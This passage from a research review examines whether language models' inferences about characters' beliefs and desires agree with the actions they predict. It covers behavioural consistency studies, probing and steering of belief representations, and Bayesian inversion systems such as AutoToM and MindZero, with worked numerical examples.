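These medians over the nine attributes are less precise than they look. Citizenship has only two groups, so its correlation must be 1 or −1, and a random ranking would score 1 half the time. If an attribute hardly affects what the characters send, the order of the averages is also mostly due to chance.

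The sizes of the effects show a mismatch more clearly. When the models estimated dollar amounts, they exaggerated how much people's attributes matter. Their estimates overstated the share of the variation in amounts explained by openness (a personality trait) by 0.54 to 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1. All three models described a far larger difference between open and less open people than they later produced.

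Mannekote and colleagues then added the model's own stated beliefs to the role-playing prompt. The correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama model and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to zero for Gemma. When they altered the beliefs slightly before adding them, no model followed them well, with correlations of 0.30, −0.14 and 0.08 between the altered beliefs and the characters' behaviour. If the Llama models had only been obeying the prompt in the earlier test, they should have followed the altered beliefs too.

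The researchers also tested predictions about individual characters. A model forecast how much its character would send in each of up to six rounds against a partner who always returned the same amount, then played the game. The score was the average error in dollars. If a model forecasts $5, $5 and $5 and then sends $5, $4 and $2, the average error is (0 + 1 + 3) / 3, or about $1.33. Errors mostly grew as the models forecast further ahead.

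Both halves of this experiment start with a kind of person and end with that person's actions. A mismatch therefore suggests that the language model has one forward model for describing people and another for playing them. It doesn't show whether either forward model agrees with the language model's inferences about mental states. But the single-round prompt requires the character's belief, desire and intention as well as the amount, so researchers could check each amount against the mental states the model had just given its character.

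### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found much better agreement when they studied a model's own beliefs about facts. Like interpretationists, they ask whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict what it will do.

The study used 500 cases from each of three areas. A model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the bluffing game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, or which version of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For every case, the model answered 16 separate prompts. In three it judged how likely something was, and in the other 13 it made a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

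Many of the decisions were the same choice in different words. In one prompt, the rule is to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%. Another offers a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise, and in a third, missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy person. Someone who only cares about the expected result should use a cutoff of 20% in all three. For example, someone who thinks the probability is 30% expects to gain 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 points from the bet and should take it.

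Smolin and Wilder assume that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision j, they fit the formula

log-odds of "yes" = α_j + β_j × log-odds of z

β_j, which must be positive, measures how sharply the decision depends on the belief. The model's cutoff is the belief at which it is equally likely to answer yes or no, which occurs when the log-odds of z equal −α_j / β_j. Suppose that β is 3 and α is 4.16 for the bet. The cutoff is then 0.2. If the model's belief is 0.3, it takes the bet with probability 0.83, and if its belief is 0.1, with probability 0.08.

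The researchers fitted the formulas on some cases and tested them on new ones. They estimated z from the three likelihood answers to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated it from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5. Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable of the nine models they tested, and much lower for less capable models. For the best models, one stated probability predicted the other answers more than 90% as well as all the remaining answers together.

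A model can have high concordance without acting as its stated beliefs imply. The formula allows any cutoff, so a model that took the 4-to-1 bet only when its belief was above 40% would be just as predictable as one that used 20%. Smolin and Wilder found that the cutoffs of GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models, were close to what the prompts implied. Weaker models' cutoffs often shifted when the wording changed, and many of these models were more reluctant to act when the choice was a bet. Their decisions depended on something like a belief, but not in the way the instructions required.

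A model could also act on information missing from its stated belief. Suppose it gives two groups of patients the same 30% chance of disease, but recommends screening more often for the group that turns out to be ill. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) shows that no nearly rational agent would behave like this if its stated beliefs were its real ones. Once we know such an agent's belief, knowing its action should not help us predict the truth any better. Smolin and Wilder applied this test to the beliefs they had inferred, and the most capable models came close to passing.

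Beliefs can also change while a model reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each line of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which line of reasoning preceded them. The belief a model reports in a new conversation may therefore differ from the one it acted on. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) handles this by asking for each probability five times, without mentioning any actions or payoffs, and averaging the answers. Averaging gives a better estimate of what the model usually believes, but not of what it believed on a particular occasion.

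### Splitting an agent's regret in two

An agent that makes a bad move may be mistaken about its situation or acting against its own beliefs. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, try to tell these two causes apart. Their agent, the open model gpt-oss-20b, moves around a small grid where it must collect a key, open a door and reach a goal.

Suppose the agent thinks it is in position 1 with probability 0.7 and in position 2 with probability 0.3. The table shows how much the agent values the place each move would take it.

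| Move | Value from position 1 | Value from position 2 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 2 | 7.6 |
| Right | 4 | 8 | 5.2 |
| Whichever is better | 10 | 8 | 9.4 |

If the agent goes right, its expected regret is 9.4 − 5.2 = 4.2, compared with an agent that knows where it is. Part of this is its own fault, because given what it believes, it should have gone left. This part, 7.6 − 5.2 = 2.4, is the belief-action gap. The remaining 9.4 − 7.6 = 1.8 is the value of the missing information, which the agent would have lost even by choosing as well as its beliefs allowed. Write V(s, a) for the value of where action a leads from state s, and E for the average over states, weighted by the agent's belief. If the agent takes action a, and max picks out the best action b, then

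belief-action gap = max E[V(s, b)] − E[V(s, a)]

value of missing information = E[max V(s, b)] − max E[V(s, b)]

Okcu and colleagues calculated both for 3,194 moves. They compared the move the model made after reasoning with the move it made when it had to answer immediately.

| Average per move | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of missing information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
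| Total expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |

On this measure, reasoning brought the agent's moves closer to its beliefs, even though the beliefs themselves seemed to become less certain.

The measure depends on estimates of the agent's beliefs and values, and both are doubtful. Instead of asking the agent what it believed, the researchers trained small programs, called probes, to infer its beliefs from its internal activity. After the agent had reasoned, the probes identified its exact position only 13.1% of the time. Yet the prompt shows the whole grid, including the agent's position, at every step, so the apparent uncertainty may come from the probes rather than the agent.

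The agent's values, inferred from its own moves separately for each condition, predicted 29.2% of new moves without reasoning and 45.2% after reasoning. Guessing among the four directions would get 25%. A poor estimate of what the agent wants can make sensible moves look inconsistent, so the gap may have shrunk partly because the estimate improved.

A few results don't depend on these estimates. In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. The researchers also tracked which move the model favoured as it reasoned, and asked it six questions about its situation along the way. The favoured move changed 682 times, but at least one answer changed between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases, so most of the changes in move didn't come from correcting a mistake about the grid.

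Adding a single sentence had far more influence. When the researchers inserted a statement that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to that move in at least 90% of cases where it had been less than 95% sure of the move it would eventually make, and in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95% sure. A neutral sentence changed its choice only 9.6% of the time.

### Why the results differ

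Several of these studies suggest that more capable models act more consistently on their beliefs. Concordance rose with capability in Smolin and Wilder's study, and in Ackerman's game only the better models could use a list of who knew what. But capability can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models did badly on the hard household tasks.

The difficulty of the choice matters too. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini play repeated games with random payoffs and state what it expected its opponent to do. Always making the best reply to these stated beliefs would have raised its expected payoff in 8.5% of trials with two available actions and 28.1% with three. The rules were otherwise alike, so adding one action was enough to make the model noticeably less consistent.

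Longer tasks also leave more room for error. In Smolin and Wilder's study, each decision takes one step, and the prompt contains everything the model needs. The household tasks allow about 19 turns on average, and an agent has to notice for itself that a teammate lacks some information before it can use that fact. An agent that made a consistent choice 95% of the time would get through 19 turns without a slip only 38% of the time. Agents can recover from some slips, but they also depend on teammates who make their own.

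The studies also score models differently. Concordance measures whether a model puts cases in the right order, even if its cutoffs are wrong, while a household task counts as a failure if a single object is out of place. The same model could score 0.9 on the first and close to zero on the second even if its beliefs influenced its actions equally in both. To find out how much each factor matters, researchers would need to vary task length while keeping the model, the beliefs and the scoring the same.

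### From a model's own actions to other people's

Acting on one's own beliefs is a different ability from understanding how other people act on theirs. Three-year-olds look for chocolate where they think it is, but many can't predict that Sally will look where she thinks it is. A language model could likewise act on its own beliefs but fail to predict how others act on theirs. Smolin and Wilder's results therefore don't show that capable models would pass Muchovej and colleagues' consistency checks, but they make it harder to attribute a failure to a general inability to connect beliefs with actions, at least for simple choices like John's.

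A model's failure to act on a belief doesn't show that its beliefs about other people are inconsistent. If it expects its opponent to play rock but plays scissors, the mistake is in its choice of move.

If models predict other people's actions by simulation, working out what they themselves would do in the same position, then mistakes in their own choices should also appear in their predictions. A test could describe a rock-paper-scissors player whose opponent has played rock fifty times in a row, and ask a model what that player will choose next. If the model answers "paper" but plays all three moves equally often when it faces such an opponent itself, it can't be predicting people by simulation.

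Smolin and Wilder's Werewolf cases could be adapted to test whether a model reasons consistently about other people, because judging whether Jamie is a werewolf means inferring a hidden role from what Jamie has said and done. The study includes the model's inferences but not its predictions of how likely a werewolf or a villager would be to behave that way. Suppose two of the six other players are werewolves, and the model predicts that a werewolf would avoid naming a suspect 60% of the time and a villager 30% of the time. If Jamie then avoids naming one, the model should raise the probability that Jamie is a werewolf from 1/3 to 1/2 and vote accordingly. The game would then show both whether the model's inferences fit its predictions and whether it acts on those inferences.

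## Looking inside models for a shared representation of belief

The actions a model predicts can agree or disagree with the mental states it infers for many reasons. Researchers with access to the model's internals can test more directly whether it uses the same representation of a character's belief for both tasks.

### Reading a belief and changing it

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates those numbers through dozens of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The activations at the last token determine the probability of each possible next token.

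Probes, like the ones for the grid-world agent, guess a fact from these activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation x by a weight w, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

P(the character believes it) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)))

Researchers fit the weights and the constant b to examples with known answers. If the probe also works on new examples, the activations contain the information. Moving the activations in the direction defined by the weights raises the probability the probe outputs.

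A probe can recover information that the model doesn't use. Okcu and colleagues make this point about their grid world, where relevant information remained available inside the model even when the model moved badly. *CoSToM* (2026) uses a more flexible probe, which inserts activations into a second copy of the same model and asks it what a character believes, wants or intends. But the second copy may work out the belief for itself from other facts about the story.

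To test whether a representation of a belief affects a model's predictions, researchers have to change its activations while keeping the prompt fixed, and see whether the answer changes. They can shift the activations along a direction (steering), replace them with activations from another prompt (patching) or set some of them to zero (ablation). If changing the representation changes the predicted action, the prediction depends on that representation. If the model also uses it to infer what someone believes, the same change should alter those inferences too.

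### Belief directions in two small models

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) was the first study to try something like this. It used Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, which are now long out of date, and stories from BigToM. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, which Noor either sees or doesn't. The researchers added a statement about which milk was in the pitcher, then trained probes on Mistral's attention heads to detect whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it.

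The probe on the best head for the truth was right 97.8% of the time, and the probe on the best head for Noor's belief was right 78.3% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. The second result is more impressive than it looks because neither the statement nor what Noor saw is enough on its own to predict her belief. She believes the "almond" statement if she saw the swap and the "oat" statement if she didn't. A probe that just adds up weighted activations can't combine these two facts, so the model must already have combined them. However, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), representations of other people's beliefs change with wording that shouldn't matter, while those of the true situation are fairly stable.

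Zhu and colleagues then steered the models along a direction that stood for "the character believes this, but it is false". They found the direction using belief questions alone, and tested it both on those questions and while the models predicted what characters would do or inferred beliefs from what characters had done. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after steering. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much more often the model names the outdated belief, or the matching action, when it should than when it shouldn't.

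| Model and task | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, belief questions | 95 → 85 | 33 → 66 | 28 → 51 |
| Mistral, action predictions | 92 → 90 | 30 → 40 | 22 → 30 |
| Mistral, beliefs from actions | 91 → 73 | 22 → 38 | 13 → 11 |
| DeepSeek, belief questions | 73 → 63 | 47 → 74 | 20 → 37 |
| DeepSeek, action predictions | 77 → 75 | 48 → 57 | 25 → 32 |
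| DeepSeek, beliefs from actions | 64 → 57 | 50 → 57 | 14 → 14 |

Steering shifted all three kinds of answer the same way, while steering along random directions changed no score by more than six points. This suggests that a single representation contributes to all three tasks.

The last column is less encouraging. After steering, both models were better at telling the two kinds of story apart when they answered belief questions and predicted actions. But when they had to infer a belief from an action, they named the outdated belief more often whatever the character had done, so steering changed these inferences without making them depend more on the action. The figures are approximate because steering also produced some invalid answers, which count as wrong.

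### Looking up who believes what

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, give a more detailed account of how a model answers questions about beliefs. They mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using simple stories. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to say what Carla believes is in the cup.

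As the model reads, it labels the characters, objects and drinks by their order of appearance. It stores each drink with the labels of its character and object. To answer the question, the model uses the labels for Carla and the cup to find the matching drink's label, "second". It then uses this label to fetch the word "coffee". The researchers call these steps lookbacks.

Their best evidence comes from patching. In another story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. The researchers copied the activations at the last token of the prompt from this story into the original. If the activations contained the answer itself, the model should say "tea". If they contained only the label "first", it should say "beer", the first drink in the original story, although that is the wrong answer in both stories. Patching at layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", and patching after layer 56 produced "tea".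 The "beer" answers would be hard to explain without something like a label.

When the story says that Bob can see what Carla does, a further lookback brings information about Carla into the model's answers about Bob. The researchers found each step using 80 cases that the model already answered correctly, so their account does not explain why the model sometimes fails.

This mechanism stores and retrieves beliefs, which a forward model could then use. But the main experiments include only questions about beliefs, so they don't show whether the language model has a forward model. Lookbacks alone wouldn't be enough to infer a belief from an action. Suppose a customer orders wine and Bob pours from an unlabelled bottle. The story doesn't state that Bob thinks the bottle holds wine, so the model has to infer this from his action. A model that relied on lookbacks could therefore answer ordinary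 belief questions perfectly and still fail to infer beliefs from actions.

### Outdated beliefs, photographs and lists

The mechanism may not be specific to minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compares three kinds of prompt with the same structure. In the belief story, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and then Bob moves the truck to Juniper Lane. The model has to say where Alice would go to find it. In the photograph version, someone photographs the truck before it moves, and the model has to say where the photograph shows it. The third kind uses Python code, in which `a` is a list. After `b = a.copy()`, `b` keeps its old values when `a` changes, but after `b = a`, `b` changes too.

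The researchers patched each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B and measured how much each patch changed the model's answer. The heads that responded to whether a belief was out of date were mainly in layers 29 to 35, and those that retrieved the answer were mainly in layers 36 to 46. The pattern of effects for outdated beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and at 0.87 with the pattern for Python lists.

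Steering gave similar results. The researchers chose 22 heads that mattered for outdated beliefs and steered them along directions taken from each kind of prompt. On the belief stories, the photograph direction had 111% of the effect of the belief direction, and the Python direction had 75%. Transfer was weaker the other way. The belief direction had 68% of the photograph direction's effect on photograph prompts and 36% of the Python direction's effect on Python prompts.

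This differs from the usual picture of the human brain, where one region responds more to false beliefs than to out-of-date photographs. The researchers didn't find a mechanism specific to beliefs, but they don't rule one out. They also steered Qwen's activations as a whole, just before the layers that retrieve the answer. When they pushed towards "out of date" in stories where the character knew about the change, the model named the old location 31% of the time. Pushing the other way made it name the new location in only 5% of false-belief stories. Something else must therefore help determine the answer.

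These results matter for consistency because the questions about the belief stories are mostly about *actions*, such as where Alice would go. A model can answer by detecting that her information is out of date and naming the old location, without considering what she wants, because she always wants to find the truck. Suppose Alice owes Bob money and wants to avoid him, and both streets lead home. She should take Juniper Lane, where the truck really is, because she believes it is on Elm Avenue. A model that only detected outdated information and retrieved the old location would answer "Elm Avenue". It also couldn't infer Alice's wishes from her route, because it would have no forward model to invert.

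With one character and two places, it is also unclear whether the signal is tied to a particular person, and a behavioural study gives some reason to doubt that it is. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) used 192 passages in which one character moves an object and another either sees this or doesn't. The mover always knows where the object is, yet the answers that Olmo2 13B, an open model, gave about the mover depended on what the other character knew. We would expect this if the model had a general signal for outdated information that it didn't tie to one person, but the study didn't look for such a signal.

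Rivière and colleagues also found a mismatch between the beliefs and actions a model predicts. After its first stage of training, Olmo2 13B did better than chance at completing sentences like "Dave thinks the book is in the" when Dave had not seen the book being moved, but worse than chance when the sentence began "Dave looks for the book in the". It tended to attribute a false belief to Dave but predict that he would look where the book actually was. Later training improved the action predictions. The word "thinks" may partly explain the belief results, since it pushed the model towards the old location even when the character had seen the move.

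### Parts shared with other tasks

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, looked for parts that models use for both theory of mind and pragmatic language, where a listener has to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony. Across 48 open models, accuracy on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68.

The researchers then compared each unit's activation in 20 of the models on stories that require theory of mind and on similar stories that don't. They zeroed the units whose activation differed most, up to 1% of the total. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of units whose activation differed least.

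Removing the theory-of-mind units lowered scores by 0.25 on theory-of-mind tasks and 0.30 on pragmatics tasks, on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. But these drops were only 0.06 and 0.07 larger than those from removing the control units, so most of the damage wasn't specific to the theory-of-mind units. Removing them also had a similar effect on entity tracking (following which objects are where). The two kinds of task may therefore share a general ability to keep track of a situation, rather than an ability to reason about minds.

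If a model uses the same bookkeeping to predict Sally's search and to explain it, losing track of her chocolate may cause mistakes in both. But the explanation still might not follow from the prediction. The study's materials could help test for a closer connection. In one set of stories, the model must predict where Tom will look for keys that someone has moved. In another, Ben rejects an offer in a bargaining game, and the model must infer what he believes about the person who made it. A researcher could remove the units found with the first set and see whether this impairs answers to the second.

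Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, studied the role of bookkeeping without looking inside a model. They had GPT-4o translate each story into a list of simple actions, such as "open" and "tell". A separate program then worked out the state of the world after each action, including who had seen or heard what, and GPT-4o used this record to answer the question. On a test about people searching a house, its accuracy on belief questions rose from 85.3% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 91.0% with this method. On questions about what the person was looking for, it rose from 43.5% to 85.7%.

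Those questions require the model to infer a desire from actions. In long stories, many errors that look like failures of inference may be failures to keep track of events, which would make a model look inconsistent even if it had a good forward model. The researchers conclude that these tests mostly measure reading and keeping track of events. This slightly overstates the case, because keeping track of who has seen what is already a large part of attributing beliefs. Losing track of events also can't easily explain why GPT-4o did so badly at inferring John's taste in fruit, since those prompts describe the whole situation in a few sentences.

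Yi and colleagues checked 40 remaining mistakes by hand and found that 27 came from faulty reasoning about a correct record. In one, Karen opens a microwave, sees chips inside and leaves them there, and GPT-4o concludes that she was looking for chips. If GPT-4o would also predict that someone looking for chips takes them when she finds them, its explanation fails the validity check.

### Changing one belief and checking both directions

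None of these studies establishes that a model uses the same representation of belief for both prediction and inference. A more decisive experiment would change a single belief that the model attributes to someone, then check whether its predictions and inferences shift together and by matching amounts.

Suppose John thinks the box holds oranges and the basket holds apples. A researcher uses only belief questions to find an edit that pushes the model towards attributing the opposite belief to John, then applies it while the model predicts where John will go. The table starts from the invented predictions in the earlier example about John and assumes that the edit works only partly. The inferred probabilities again follow from Bayes' rule with equal priors.

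| What John likes | Predicted probability of the basket, before | After | Inferred probability if he goes there, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only apples | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Only oranges | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Next, the researcher tells the model that John went to the basket, applies the same edit and asks what he likes. If the model uses the same belief and the same forward model in both directions, its probability that he likes only apples should fall from 0.79 to about 0.42. If the probability stays at 0.79, the inference must rely on something else. If it falls only to 0.6, the two directions may share a representation of the belief but relate it to actions differently.

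The edit must change John's belief without changing the room, so the model should still answer correctly about what the containers really hold. The edit might simply make the model more likely to say "oranges". To rule this out, the researcher can send John to the box instead, where the same edit should make the model less likely to infer that he likes only oranges.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this experiment on a language model. Zhu and colleagues came closest, because they used one edit for both predictions and inferences. But they reported average accuracy, which doesn't show whether the answers about each story changed together. They also asked the models to infer the same belief the edit pushed them towards, which mainly shows that the edit worked. Asking for a desire would show whether the model uses the belief to explain the action.

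Researchers have done half of the experiment on purpose-built systems. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi et al., 2026) describes a model trained on simulated pedestrians walking to one of 24 places. The model infers which places a walker likes and which ones the walker thinks are open, then predicts the destination from these inferences and the path so far. When the researchers replaced the inferred preferences with a preference for one type of place, the predicted probability that the walker would go to that type rose by an average of 0.34. Marking the real destination as closed in the walker's inferred beliefs lowered its probability by only 0.015 for familiar walkers and 0.024 for new ones. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) also reports that changing inferred beliefs changes predicted actions. In both systems,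 however, the designers built in the link from beliefs to actions, and these tests check only the predictions.

The full experiment requires access to activations, so outside researchers can't run it on GPT-4o, but they could use open models such as Llama-3-70B. It would be harder with models that reason in writing before they answer, because they might restate John's original belief and undo the edit. The researcher would have to keep applying the edit as the model writes and check that the reasoning reflects the new belief.

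## Systems that infer mental states by inverting their own predictions

Muchovej and colleagues inverted GPT-4o's action predictions only to check its inferences, but other researchers use the inversion itself to infer mental states. In their systems, a language model estimates how likely an action is under each possible mental state, and an ordinary program applies Bayes' rule to those estimates. The resulting inference is therefore consistent with the model's predictions, even if the model would have answered differently when asked directly.

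An early system of this kind, BIP-ALM (2024), could handle only people looking for objects in a home, because its designers had to specify the possible goals and beliefs by hand. Newer systems leave more of this to the language model. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) applies the method to a robot that infers what its human partner is trying to build.

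### AutoToM, step by step

The system that Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, describe is meant to handle any question about anyone's mental states. It uses GPT-4o for these steps, apart from the arithmetic:

1. Extract the observable facts from the story, such as where things are and what the person did and said.
2. Propose the fewest mental variables that could answer the question, starting with the last event only. The variables can include what the person observed, believes and wants.
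3. Write a few hypotheses for each variable, and drop those that fit the story badly.
4. Estimate each link separately, for instance how likely the action is given a certain belief and goal. A program then combines the estimates into a probability for each answer.
5. If the result is too uncertain, add another variable or an earlier event and repeat.

One item from BigToM is about a florist called Kavya, who sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowing, and she starts arranging them into a bouquet for a customer. The item asks whether she believes the roses are fresh. AutoToM's initial model contains only the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believes. This does not determine whether she noticed the damage, so AutoToM gives each answer a probability of 0.5.

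When AutoToM then adds her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet, the probability that she thinks the roses are fresh rises to 0.97. The paper doesn't give the estimates behind this figure, but the ones in this table would produce it.

| What Kavya believes | Prior | Probability that she uses these roses | Product | Inferred probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are fresh | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.485 | 0.97 |
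| They are damaged | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.03 |

To decide when to stop, AutoToM scores each version of its model:

score = −(entropy of the answer) − 0.02 × (number of mental variables)

Entropy measures uncertainty and is 0.693 when two answers are equally likely. Kavya's initial model has two mental variables and scores −0.733, below the threshold of −0.693. The revised model has three variables and an entropy of 0.135, so it scores −0.195 and AutoToM stops. With three variables and two possible answers, a probability of about 0.67 for either answer would have been enough for AutoToM to stop.

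More confident inferences score higher, even when they are wrong. In another story, an apprentice replaces the peanut butter in a chef's soup with tomato paste. AutoToM wrongly inferred that the chef had seen the swap and believed the soup contained tomato paste. It corrected its answer only after a user pointed out the mistake.

AutoToM also builds a new model for each question, so it could use different variables when predicting an action than when inferring the mental states behind it. It has a separate prompt for deciding which of two possible next actions is better. This design guarantees that each inference is consistent with the estimates used to compute it, but not that answers to different questions are consistent with each other.

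### Accuracy against the same model answering directly

Inverting GPT-4o's predictions improved its accuracy on all five tests that Zhang, Jin and colleagues used. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | GPT-4o asked directly | AutoToM with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi (beliefs about where objects are) | 77.0 | 88.3 |
| BigToM | 82.4 | 86.9 |
| MMToM-QA (people searching a home) | 44.0 | 83.0 |
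| MuMA-ToM (people helping or hindering each other) | 63.6 | 81.4 |
| Hi-ToM (beliefs about beliefs) | 50.0 | 72.5 |
| Average | 63.4 | 82.4 |

BigToM's results are the most informative about consistency because it tests inference in both directions. AutoToM scored 92.5% and GPT-4o 92.3% on its 800 forward questions. On its 400 questions about the belief behind an action, AutoToM scored 75.8% and GPT-4o 62.8%. We would expect this if GPT-4o has a fairly good forward model but makes little use of it when inferring beliefs from actions.

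AutoToM's probabilities also matched people's judgments of the hungry student and the food trucks more closely than GPT-4o's direct ratings did. The correlation with people's ratings was 0.88 for AutoToM and 0.30 for GPT-4o on desires, and 0.73 and 0.04 on beliefs. These figures come from only seven scenes.

### Extra computation or better prompts

AutoToM queries GPT-4o about 27 times per question on average, so extra computation could explain some of its advantage. Reasoning helps even without explicit inversion. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 60.9% on the five tests and its reasoning version averaged 74.2%, a gain of 13 points, compared with 19 for AutoToM. But computation alone isn't enough, since a version of AutoToM that always considered every event in the story used almost twice as many tokens and scored lower, at 77.9%.

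The prompts may also help. One includes the assumption that someone who wants to help is likely to bring an object to where the other person wants it, so part of GPT-4o's forward model comes from the researchers.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) separates these explanations better. In its main example, a person walks past an open Chinese restaurant, finds that the Japanese one further on is closed, and comes back to eat Chinese food. The most natural explanation is that the person likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. This was one of 20 hypotheses, each with a starting probability of 5%. Its probability rose to 48.4% when the researchers inverted GPT-4o's predictions, but fell to 1.2% when they asked GPT-4o directly.

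They then compared five methods on ten such walks, giving each the same hypotheses and priors. The table shows how closely the inferred probabilities correlated with those of an ideal Bayesian observer, for four of the seven models they tested.

| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts actions, program applies Bayes' rule | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
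| Model predicts actions, then applies Bayes' rule itself | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.52 | −0.02 |
| One prompt asks for all the steps | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| "Think step by step" | 0.26 | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.21 |
| Direct answer | 0.22 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.15 |

GPT-4o didn't need the program, since it could apply Bayes' rule to its own predictions. Most of its improvement came from a single prompt to predict actions under each hypothesis before inferring anything. General encouragement to reason made hardly any difference. Better prompting therefore explains much of the gain, but the prompt directs GPT-4o to use its forward model, which a system with a single causal model should do without being prompted. The other models improved more when the researchers asked about each hypothesis separately, and the weakest also needed the program to do the arithmetic.

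### How often inverted and direct answers disagree

Both papers report only overall results, not the answers to each question, so readers can't count how often a model's inverted predictions disagree with its direct answers.

Average accuracy still limits how often two methods' answers can have differed. On MMToM-QA, AutoToM's accuracy was 39 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's, so their answers must have differed on at least 39% of the questions. Because each question has two options, they can have differed on at most 73%. Gelpí and colleagues found a larger gap with GPT-4 on the test's questions about what people want after searching has changed their beliefs. GPT-4 got 2.7% right when asked directly and 80.4% with inversion, so at least 77.7% of the answers differed.

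For the restaurant walks, we can calculate a limit on the correlation between the two kinds of answer. If one set of answers correlates with the ideal observer at r and another at s, their correlation with each other can't exceed

r × s + √((1 − r²) × (1 − s²))

The limit is 0.53 for GPT-4o, whose correlations are 0.943 and 0.219, and 0.18 for GPT-4o mini, assuming that both correlations cover the same walks and hypotheses. The comparison is close to the Bayesian check. Because the prompts stated the priors, unknown priors can't explain the disagreement. However, the models reasoned about the person's situation before predicting actions but not before answering directly. When GPT-4o was prompted to "think step by step", its limit rose only to 0.57, so its inferences and predictions still disagreed when it reasoned in its own way.

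*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* presents a way to compare single inferences using a party game. Every player except the chameleon knows a secret word, and players take turns giving one-word clues. For each player, the researchers tell the model that this player is the chameleon and record the probability it assigns to the latest clue. They can then use these probabilities to check whether the model's stated suspicions change as much as Bayes' rule requires.

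### Training a model to answer in one pass

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a small model to give the inverted answer without doing the inversion each time. The model reads what a person has done, lists several hypotheses about the person's mental state, and gives each a probability q. A separate evaluator estimates how likely the actions are under each hypothesis. In a grid world the evaluator is a planning program, and in a simulated home it is a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B. Writing a for the actions and m for a hypothesis, the reward is

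the sum of q × ln[P(a | m) × P(m)] − the sum of q × ln q

For Mara's walk to the far cafe, P(a | m) × P(m) is 0.24 if she prefers the cake there and 0.07 if she doesn't. The table shows the reward for three possible answers.

| Probability the model gives to the preference | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | −1.49 |
| 0.77 | −1.17 |
| 0.99 | −1.38 |

The reward is highest at 0.77, the probability given by Bayes' rule. Training therefore pushes the model towards strictly consistent answers without needing labels for the true mental states.

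The models answered questions about goals and beliefs 1.7 to 2.5 times as accurately after training as before. Zhang, Lu and colleagues also used the models to guide a helper that watches someone do housework, infers the goal and fetches things. With Qwen3-4B, the helper sped up the task by 2.3% before training and 19.1% after (the time without help divided by the time with help, minus 1).

Qwen3-235B scored only 12.3% when the researchers asked it for goals directly, although the small model had learned from its estimates. This suggests that the large model's judgments about actions contain information that it doesn't use when asked about goals. But the small model had also trained in this kind of household, which could explain the difference. Gemini 3 Flash reached 17.7% without such training, so explicit training on action likelihoods may matter less for stronger models.

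This training makes the small model's inferences fit the *evaluator's* forward model. The small model's own action predictions may not have changed, and Zhang, Lu and colleagues don't compare them with its inferences. The small model could still fail the Bayesian check.

### Wrong likelihoods, missing hypotheses and cost

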